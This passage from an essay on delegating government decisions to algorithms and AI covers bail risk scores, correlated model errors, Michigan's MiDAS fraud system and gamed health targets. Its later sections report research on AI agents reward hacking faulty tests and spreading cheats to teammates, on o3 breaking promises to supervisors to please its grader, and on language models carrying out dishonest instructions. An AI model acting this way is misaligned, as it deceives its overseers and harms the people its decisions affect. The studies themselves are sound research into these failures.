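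Judges who saw the score agreed with it slightly more often, but their decisions were no more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened had the score decided alone. Since it never did, they could calculate only a range for each error rate. The ranges were still narrow enough to show that the score would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did, especially on non-white defendants. The score also made more errors in total when the outcome was new violent crime.

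The researchers then gave the same facts about each defendant to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to choose. It was also harsher than the judges and made more errors overall. Llama 3 is far behind the models of late 2026, so its result is little evidence of how they would perform. But a better model given the same dozen facts would still have had less information than a judge who had held a hearing. The analysis used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases.

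*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in a sister trial in Utah, where judges were much stricter than in Wisconsin. Without the score, Utah's judges released only about 18% of defendants without cash bail, compared with about 75% in Wisconsin. The score was similarly strict in both states, recommending something stricter than simple release for 34% of defendants in Utah and cash bail for 37% in Wisconsin. It was therefore harsher than the judges in Wisconsin and much more lenient than those in Utah. Utah's judges set cash bail where the score favoured release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the score, and in 46.1% when they did.

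Utah's judges decided from files, without a hearing. Imai and colleagues obtained those files, including the arresting officers' sworn statements, so they could compare defendants who had looked alike to both the judge and the algorithm. They also noted that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would change that. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of missing court. One would turn up if his own money were at stake, while the other would forget the date either way. Bail would help only with the first. For some people, bail might even make a new arrest more likely.

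Imai and colleagues therefore assigned weights to the harm of cash bail, the harm of new crime, and the regret of having imposed bail on someone who did not need it. They varied these weights and compared judges who had the score with judges who did not. Neither group did better under every set of weights. In general, the more harmful cash bail was assumed to be, the better the judges with the score did, as one would expect if the score leads harsh judges to release more people.

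### Why the bail studies disagree

| Study | Algorithm | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues, New York City | Machine-learning model built for the study | Judges' past decisions | Algorithm better in simulation |
| Angelova and colleagues, mid-Atlantic city | Risk score in use | Judges who saw the score, at the same release rate | Algorithm better than 90% of judges |
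| Ben-Michael and colleagues, Wisconsin | Public Safety Assessment; Llama 3 | Judges with and without the score | Judges better; advice made no difference |
| Imai and colleagues, Utah | Public Safety Assessment | Judges with the score against judges without it | Depends on the costs assigned |

The most important difference between the studies is how they treat severity. In an invented example, 20 of 100 defendants would misbehave if released.

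| Decision-maker | Unnecessary bail | Missed misconduct | Total errors | Total if a miss counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, bail for 25 | 15 | 10 | 25 | 55 |
| Score, bail for 37 | 23 | 6 | 29 | 47 |
| Score, bail for 25 | 14 | 9 | 23 | 50 |

The score makes more errors than the judge when it recommends bail for 37 people and fewer when it recommends bail for 25. It ranks the defendants in the same order both times, and only the cutoff changes. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which is like comparing the first row with the third, while the Wisconsin analysis used the recommendations as given, which is like comparing the first row with the second. If missing a dangerous defendant is four times as bad as requiring bail unnecessarily, the harsher cutoff, which recommends bail for 37 people, becomes the best of the three.

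Ben-Michael and colleagues tested how much their result depended on such weights. When the outcome was a missed court date, they could confidently prefer the judges if an unnecessary bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. When the outcome was violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. Below those weights the answer was unclear, and the score was not clearly better at any weight they tried. A badly chosen weight alone therefore doesn't explain the Wisconsin result, although a different cutoff might have changed it.

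Accuracy also depends on the outcome being predicted. A missed court date is fairly easy to record, whereas the number of rearrests depends partly on where the police patrol. The algorithms also differ in quality. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most risk tools in use are old-fashioned statistical formulas, and they found only one deployed tool, for parole in Pennsylvania, that used advanced machine learning. Reviewers found that six pretrial tools scored from 0.64 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one defendant who went on to misbehave and one who did not, such a tool would give the first a higher score about two times in three. It is not surprising that a good judge can match this.

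Averages across officials can also mislead. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) shows why, using doctors. For example, a cautious doctor might catch 80% of risky pregnancies and raise false alarms in 64% of safe ones, while a relaxed doctor catches 20% with false alarms in 4%. An algorithm could match either doctor exactly by changing its cutoff for flagging a pregnancy as risky. But the doctors' average is 50% caught with 34% false alarms, and the same algorithm might catch 58% at that false alarm rate. It appears more skilled than the doctors only because they differ in how cautious they are. A shared guideline on caution could close this gap without replacing either doctor.

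Feng and colleagues compared their algorithm with each doctor separately, using data from free health checks in China for couples planning a pregnancy. The algorithm clearly outperformed 46.1% of the doctors. Replacing only those doctors' diagnoses with the algorithm's raised the share of risky pregnancies caught by 46.6% and cut false alarms by 10.1%. An agency that keeps records of each official's results could do the same.

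Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the field and conclude that risk tools have predictive power, but that comparisons with human judges give mixed results. They find that the tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and add that the evidence cannot show whether better tools would change this. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, and much of the laboratory work tested members of the public rather than judges. In one well-known experiment, lay people predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm, but they were told after each guess whether they were right. Without that feedback, which few judges get, people did considerably worse.

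### Language models on judges' cases

Much official work is applying rules to facts rather than predicting behaviour, and language models can now do this. In two experiments, researchers gave models cases that real judges had decided in earlier studies.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a war-crimes appeal that other researchers had designed and tested on 31 US federal judges. Those researchers varied whether an earlier ruling favoured upholding the conviction and whether the defendant was remorseful or had mocked the tribunal. When the earlier ruling favoured conviction, the judges always upheld the conviction of the defendant who had mocked the tribunal, but upheld that of the remorseful defendant only 40% of the time. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 24 of 25 runs for the defendant who had mocked the tribunal and in all 25 for the remorseful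 one. Law students had behaved much like GPT-4o. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o worked from summaries of the longest documents and the earlier ruling was persuasive rather than binding.

In the other, more ordinary case, Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave GPT-5 a dispute about a car accident that 61 federal judges had decided. The plaintiff had suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and disfigurement. Kansas law capped damages for such harm at $250,000, Nebraska law did not, and the judge had to choose which law applied. Half of the versions of the case were set in a Wyoming court, which must use the law of the state where the accident happened. The others were set in South Dakota, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The designers took this to mean the state where both parties lived.

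GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Neither favoured the more sympathetic party to a statistically significant degree. Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and GPT-4o 90%, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored only 50%. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it applied the law of the parties' home state whatever the rule was. An agency that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have found no errors.

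The 200 runs measure one model's consistency and are not comparable to a sample of 200 judges. The judges also had only 50 minutes, with no clerks or colleagues to consult. Even so, the gap is very large and has widened as models have improved. For routine questions with a settled legal answer, the best models now look more accurate than judges working quickly and alone.

### Is departing from the law an error?

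The 52% figure is based on counting every departure from the designers' answer as a mistake. Posner and Saran doubt this is right for South Dakota, where courts are supposed to consider several connections and have room to choose the place of the accident. Some judges may have used discretion the law gave them.

Many of the departures also followed a pattern. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. The file described the plaintiff's injuries in gruesome detail, and the judges may have thought it unjust to deny her full compensation. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down its state's cap in 2019, after the judges had taken part in 2017 and 2018. Legal realists, who hold that judges also decide by their sense of justice and good policy, would say that such departures are how the law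 improves. On that view, a model that never departs from the rules could stop the law from developing.

This argument has some force, but the two kinds of departure differ. The Kansas court ruled openly on whether the cap was constitutional, and other lawyers could dispute its reasons. Most of the judges' opinions in the experiment did not mention the cap's effect. Wyoming's rule gave them no discretion, but in the version where it required the cap and the plaintiff was sympathetic, only about a third of the handful of judges applied it. Some judges may have misread where the plaintiff lived. It seems fair to count a departure as an error when the law leaves no room for it and the judge does not admit to it, and as a judgement when the law leaves room and the judge explains it. By this test, the judges did better than 52%, but worse than GPT-5.

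### Goals that accuracy cannot settle

Officials' decisions vary partly because officials disagree about values. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a strict judge and a lenient one may assess a defendant's risk identically and still rule differently, because one is more concerned about freeing a dangerous person and the other about jailing a harmless one. Someone has to make the same trade-off when choosing an algorithm's cutoff. At present, the cutoff is often set in a local formula, such as the one that turned the Public Safety Assessment's scores into recommendations in Wisconsin.

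Fairness between groups raises a similar problem. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in group A would reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. An algorithm flags 50 people in A, of whom 30 would reoffend, and 20 people in B, of whom 12 would. In both groups, 60% of the people flagged would reoffend, and the algorithm catches 60% of those who would reoffend. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in A who would not reoffend, or 40%, and only 8 of the 80 in B, or 10%.

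The designers could raise the cutoff for group A until people who would not reoffend faced the same risk of a wrongful flag in both groups. Then either flagged people in the two groups would reoffend at different rates, or the algorithm would catch a smaller share of the reoffenders in A. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect predictor, whether a judge or an algorithm, can equalise all three figures. Perfect prediction would remove the conflict, but the pretrial tools in use are far from perfect.

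## What happens when many decisions are wrong in the same way?

Two benefits offices with the same expected error rate can expose the public to very different risks. Suppose each decides 100,000 claims a year and can expect to get 5% of them wrong. In the first office, each claim has an independent 5% chance of error, so the office will almost always make between 4,800 and 5,200 errors. The second office uses a program that has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that makes every decision wrong, so it makes either no errors or 100,000. The expected total is 5,000 in both offices, but the standard deviation, which measures how far a total typically strays from its average, is about 69 in the first and about 21,800 in the second.

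Real offices fall somewhere in between. Suppose that the errors in any two cases have a correlation of r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always occur together. For n cases with an error rate of p, the variance of the total is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

With 100,000 cases, a correlation of 0.01 between errors raises the standard deviation of the number of errors from 69 to about 2,180. A test on a few hundred old files would be very unlikely to reveal a correlation that small.

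Each claimant faces the same 5% risk in both offices, so the difference matters only if harm grows faster than the number of errors, as it often does. A tribunal that can hear 6,000 appeals a year could correct 5,000 errors within the year but would need almost 17 years to correct 100,000. Shared errors also make reapplying useless, because the same flaw affects the new application.

### How much is a second opinion worth?

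An agency could show each case to several deciders and average their answers. Unrelated errors partly cancel out, but shared errors do not. If n deciders are equally noisy and the errors of each pair have a correlation of r, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent deciders:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Number of deciders | Independent opinions if r = 0.2 | Independent opinions if r = 0.77 |
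|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

However many deciders the agency adds, the result never exceeds 1/r.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. For human forecasters, Spiro cites an earlier study's range of 0.1 to 0.3. This contrast is suggestive at best, because the models are old by the standards of late 2026 and the method inflates the correlation. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

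*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions with four options, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On a harder set, mostly with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An agency that buys the two best models may therefore get many of the same mistakes from both.

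Language models also often make the same mistakes on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent models. Human panels of similar size were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent opinions. But Kohli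 took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, which may favor the human panels.

### Similar models or hard questions?

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that measurements of it depend on how the researcher expects independent models to behave. Suppose that two models each get half of 100 questions right. If every question were equally hard, independent models would both fail on about 25. If instead 50 questions were easy, with a 10% failure rate, and 50 were hard, with a 90% failure rate, independent models would both fail on about 41.

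When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in the data that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the excess similarity between models shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. The results also depended on which models were compared. OpenAI's models looked unrelated when compared only with one another, because any question they all failed counted as hard. Their similarity reappeared when the comparison included other companies' models. Jo and colleagues conclude that one of the two datasets cannot settle the matter, while the other shows some real monoculture, with models clustering by developer.

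A second model that fails on the same hard cases as the first adds little, but the reason they both fail matters when an agency decides what else to try. An official might help if the cases are hard only for models, but will not help much if they are hard for everyone. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each question. This measure explained at most about a third of the gap between the nine models' accuracy and that of an independent panel, so many of the models' shared errors were probably on questions that people do not find especially hard.

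### A better tool with worse results

Sharing an algorithm can do damage even when the algorithm works as intended and is more accurate than the alternatives. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two employers who hire from the same pool of candidates, one after the other in random order. Each can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both.

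A simplified example shows why. Suppose the pool contains one outstanding candidate. Each firm's evaluator has a 50% chance of spotting her, independently of the other firm's evaluator, and the algorithm has a 70% chance. If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so if the algorithm misses her, neither firm hires her. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
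|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| The algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. The applicant then gets a job 70% of the time. If both firms had kept their evaluators, she would have got a job 75% of the time, and each firm would have been better off too.

The effect has limits. In this example, an algorithm that spotted her more than 75% of the time would beat the two evaluators. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that a shared algorithm could pool everything the separate evaluators know. In their simulations, a pooled algorithm chose the best candidates, separate evaluators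 came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse than both. They are unsure whether pooling is practical, since someone would have to collect the information. Among public bodies, the problem would mostly affect those that compete, such as research councils choosing among the same applicants.

### Refused everywhere

Monoculture could also concentrate harm on particular people. Suppose that three offices each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants. If their errors are unrelated, only one applicant in 1,000 will be wrongly refused by all three. If they use the same program, one in ten will be. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this systemic failure, and other researchers call it systemic exclusion. In the paper's experiments, training several models on the same data reliably made systemic failure more common. Building them on the same general-purpose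 model had mixed effects, depending on how the developers adapted it.

People can also face human prejudice at one office after another, but some offices are more prejudiced than others. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to contact for an interview. An applicant whom one firm rejected out of prejudice still had a reasonable chance at the next.

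Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of those 20% may have been rejected everywhere because they were unsuitable.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture, in which many firms use the same model, excludes more people overall. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job whichever models the firms use. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another that uses the same model, because the first firm's favourite is no longer available. Kim and colleagues found that when each applicant could take only one job, those who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model.

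This is a good reply where the number of places is fixed, as with jobs or social housing, but it does not cover entitlements. Anyone who meets the conditions for a disability benefit should get it, and a wrongful refusal does not free up a place for someone else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that people do better with varied algorithms if everyone above a fixed score succeeds. Most benefits work this way, so systemic exclusion is a more serious problem for governments than for the labour market, where researchers have mostly studied it.

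An agency cannot always prevent shared errors by training several models on the data it has. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish errors due to chance in training, which can change when a model is retrained, from errors due to gaps in the data. If the records contain nobody from a small group of eligible people, every model trained on those records may refuse the whole group.

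### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) shows what correlated error can do. From October 2013 to August 2015, it searched the state's unemployment-insurance records for fraud and imposed penalties, often without anyone checking. According to Government Technology, Michigan's penalties were four times the disputed amount, the highest in the country, and the state collected them from wages and tax refunds. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state's auditor told the agency to explain its accusations better.

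Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed every finding that the accused person had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results.

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
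| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In all, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, and refunded $20.8 million. The 93% error rate often given for MiDAS comes from the first 20,000 or so computer-only cases that the agency reviewed (Associated Press, 2017). Appeals had settled only 4,955 other cases.

A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing, because in most of the reversed cases people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. The table also does not show how much the investigators helped, because the agency did not choose their cases at random. The investigators may have received cases with better evidence, or talked to claimants and learned things the computer could not know.

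Even so, a reversal rate of 44% is very high for findings that had involved a person. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on these cases, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), shows the main reason. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but entitlement to benefits depended on each week. To see whether someone had worked while claiming, the agency spread the wages evenly over the quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The agency would credit her with $500 every week, so she would seem to have hidden earnings in weeks when she had none. (Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged incomes in a similar way.) This practice accounted for 72% of the reversals in the interim report, and the US Department of Labor later disallowed it.

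When investigators relied on the same averages as the computer, they were bound to make the same errors. In the formula, r was close to 1 for those cases, so a second opinion added almost nothing.

What went wrong in the computer-only cases is less clear. State officials would not say whether data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe had transferred properly, according to Government Technology. Bridge Michigan reports that the state paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class-action lawsuit and awarded a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

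### Errors that spread after deployment

MiDAS made the same mistakes everywhere because it was one system. AI agents can also pick up errors from one another while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer, and the instructions forbade this. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault.

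In the main experiments, which used an OpenAI model called gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

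Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three more rounds, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest ones stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings. In smaller teams, warnings were much less effective once the record showed a cheat as accepted.

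The experiments were limited to programming problems, most used one model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a new problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time. Still, an agency that tested gpt-5.6-luna one agent at a time would have seen a cheating rate of 7% and had little reason to expect 94%. If agents handling benefit claims shared notes, a shortcut such as entering a default income to pass a completeness check might spread the same way.

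### Officials share errors too

Human officials can also make the same mistakes as one another. A circular containing a misreading of a law reaches every office on the same day, and a monthly target for closing cases puts every caseworker under the same pressure. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials applied the same harsh reading of the rules for years. Officials also share prejudices. Hedden and Raghavan cite studies showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents.

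Some of the models' shared errors may come from people. Spiro found that the models were most biased on much the same topics as human forecasters had been before ChatGPT existed, with a correlation of 0.87, though across only five topics. The correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 that he cites between people comes from crowds of forecasters, who share no manager, manual or target, so the correlation between caseworkers in one agency is probably higher. But it is unlikely to be close to 1, given how much judges differ on similar asylum and bail cases.

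Shared errors also have an advantage, because an agency can correct them together. To find 5,000 unrelated errors among 100,000 files, it would have to recheck every file. If the errors all came from one faulty threshold, it could fix the program once and search its records for everyone affected. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias is easier to detect when every outcome depends on one algorithm than when the bias emerges from many algorithms.

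But someone has to look for the fault. MiDAS made automatic fraud findings for 22 months, and the agency took another two years to finish its review. Refunds also cannot undo all the harm to people who go without the money in the meantime.

### When different deciders are worth having

An agency could reduce the risk of getting every case wrong by dividing its cases among different deciders. Suppose it splits 100,000 claims at random among four programs instead of giving them all to one, and each program has an independent 5% chance of a flaw that makes all its decisions wrong. The expected number of errors is still 5,000, but the chance of getting all 100,000 wrong falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 160,000. The chance that at least one program fails rises to about 19%, but a failure would usually affect only 25,000 claims. It would also be easier to notice, because the flawed program's refusal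 rate would differ from those of the other three.

Dividing claims among several programs would also lead to unequal treatment. Until the agency found the flaw, a claimant's result would depend on which program processed the file, and even sound programs would give different results in borderline cases. The benefit also depends on the programs having different flaws, and the studies of language models suggest that buying from four companies does not guarantee this.

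Dividing decisions among different systems or officials is worth the extra expense when a shared error could do serious harm before anyone noticed it, and when the law leaves room for reasonable people to disagree. Sentencing may be an example, because its aims are contested. Where the law gives a definite answer, as it does on most questions of income and eligibility, it is better to apply one rule to everyone and spend the money on finding faults in that rule.

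An agency can find shared errors cheaply by checking a random sample of decisions. It could let one program decide all 100,000 claims and have people redo 2,000 of them from the original evidence. If a flaw affected one case in 100, the sample would contain about 20 examples. The checkers need to avoid the program's shortcuts, or they may repeat its errors. In Michigan, checkers would probably have exposed the wage averaging within days if they had asked employers for weekly wages, but they would have approved it if they had used the agency's own method.

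## Will the delegate follow its instructions, and will it refuse unlawful ones?

A delegate can fail its principal by drifting from the goal the principal set, and it can fail the public by obeying an unlawful order. Fixing one problem can worsen the other. An agency that trains its staff to do exactly as they are told will see less drift, but fewer of them will object when a minister orders something illegal.

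### Hitting the target

From 2001, the English health service gave its trusts (the public bodies that run hospitals and ambulances) a yearly star rating based mainly on a few numerical targets. The government published the ratings, and managers of poorly rated trusts were more likely to lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror" and compares it to Soviet planning.

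Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of the calls they graded as immediately life-threatening within eight minutes. The target dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40%. It began to count towards star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reached nearly 70%. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, point out that the whole United Kingdom had this target, but only England tied it to a public ranking.

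Some of the reported improvement did not happen. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The corrections showed up as a spike at eight minutes in a graph of response times. Suppose a trust reaches 700 of 1,000 life-threatening calls in time. If its staff falsely record another 50 as under eight minutes, the trust meets the target, but no patient gets help any sooner. Trusts also varied in the share of calls they graded as life-threatening, from under 10% to over 50%, and the grading rules sometimes put urgent patients behind less serious cases.

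A hospital eye clinic had a target for how long patients waited for a first appointment. It met the target without falsifying anything, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Still, the targets probably did a lot of good. In March 2003, England reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. In 2004–05, hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency department patients within four hours. In a survey, 77% of patients said they were dealt with in that time, up from 69% two years earlier. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported progress was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the figures.

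Bevan and Hood also sort managers by motive. "Saints" report their own failures, as a London hospital did when it suspended its heart and lung transplants after a run of bad results. "Honest triers" neither advertise their failures nor hide them. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but will manipulate the numbers if they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" do not share those goals and conceal what they are doing. In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their targets. They suspect the share was growing as honest managers learned that honesty put them at a disadvantage.

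### Pleasing the grader

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score stands in for what the developer wants, as the eight-minute target stood in for prompt care. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, as the agents in Vaid's experiments did when they cheated to pass a faulty test. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that developers' own reports show recent leading models still do this.

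A more general trait, reward-seeking, is harder to detect. Suppose an agency trains one model that aims to decide claims correctly and another that aims to get high scores from the grader. The two will behave identically as long as the grader rewards correct decisions, and will differ only once the grader makes mistakes or stops checking.

To tell such models apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and company leaders who wanted honesty. For the other, the two preferences were swapped. Each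 copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was given a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when grader rewarded completion | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The leaders always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so a model that followed the leaders would have shown the reverse pattern. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so documents about a grader that rewarded completion hardly changed its behaviour. Documents about a grader that rewarded honesty made it keep its promise. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result.

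Højmark and colleagues also used trivial preferences, such as whether code should have single or double quotation marks. As training progressed, o3 sided more often with the grader against users, company leaders and an invented European law. Its choices among the other three changed much less, so training seems to have strengthened the grader's influence in particular. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and weak on others.

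This evidence comes from one training run of an older model on mostly short programming tasks, and the models that companies sell have had safety training. It shows that ordinary training can produce reward-seeking, but not how much of it a benefits agency would find in a model it bought today. Still, the result makes a good score on an honesty test less reassuring, because a reward-seeking model that recognises the test will pass it and may behave differently when nobody is grading it.

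### Why the trait spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common and measures each one. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere.

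Suppose a model gets 10,000 training attempts. A trick that works on only one kind of task can earn a reward 10,000 times if every attempt involves that kind of task, but only 100 times if the attempts are spread evenly across 100 kinds. A habit of working out what the grader will reward could help on all 10,000 attempts in both cases. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, a forum post on the same question, even a very rare habit of this kind comes to dominate if the training is varied enough.

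This is awkward for governments, because a general-purpose model needs varied training to be useful across many offices. Broad training does not have to produce reward-seeking, since working out what the user wants would also help on every task. But training reinforces whatever the grader scores highly, so it favours reward-seeking wherever the score conflicts with what the user wants.

### How a manager differs from a model

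The health managers and the models both responded to a measure that stood in for a goal. But the managers came to the job with careers to protect and their own convictions. Fear of dismissal explains much of the gaming, and professional conscience explains why a hospital would suspend its own transplants. A model's aims come from training, and its developers may not know what they are.

Those aims can also be hard to infer from what the model writes. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic, which used a tool to examine the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of being graded, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Officials hide their motives too, but their colleagues know them for years and can often tell whether they mean well or only want to be rated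 well.

On the other hand, researchers can run experiments on a model that would be impossible on a person. They can give two copies of a model opposite beliefs and compare what each does, but they could not copy a hospital manager to test whether beliefs about the star ratings led to altered records. An agency could ask its supplier for such a test before granting the model a decision right. It could also keep checking results that the grader never scored, such as follow-up appointments at the eye clinic in the English case.

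### Requests to cheat

Perfect obedience is dangerous when the instruction is wrong. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes experiments that tested how people delegate dishonesty and whether the delegates comply. In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more when a higher number was reported. Some reported the result themselves. Others had a machine report it and controlled the machine by writing explicit rules, choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

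*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the study, says that about 95% of people were honest when they reported a number themselves, but only 12% to 16% were when they could delegate to an AI by setting it a goal. Choosing "profit" as the goal let them benefit from a lie without telling the AI to lie. An earlier version of the study, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that the effect held whether people chose to delegate or had to. A minister who tells a system to "reduce overpayments" could similarly benefit from misconduct without ordering it.

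Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language, some for human agents and some for language models. They also added a task in which agents reported income for tax. People did not always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans, but the machines were more likely to comply. Human agents carried out fully dishonest instructions 42% of the time in the die-roll task and 26% in the tax task, while language models did so 93% and 61% of the time. Explicitly banning the specific kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance with dishonest instructions but usually did not end it.

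The models tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The human agents were volunteers playing for small sums, so they had less to lose by refusing than an official who depends on a salary and answers to a superior. The experiments are better evidence that models need specific training or instructions to refuse than that officials would refuse reliably.

### Many hands

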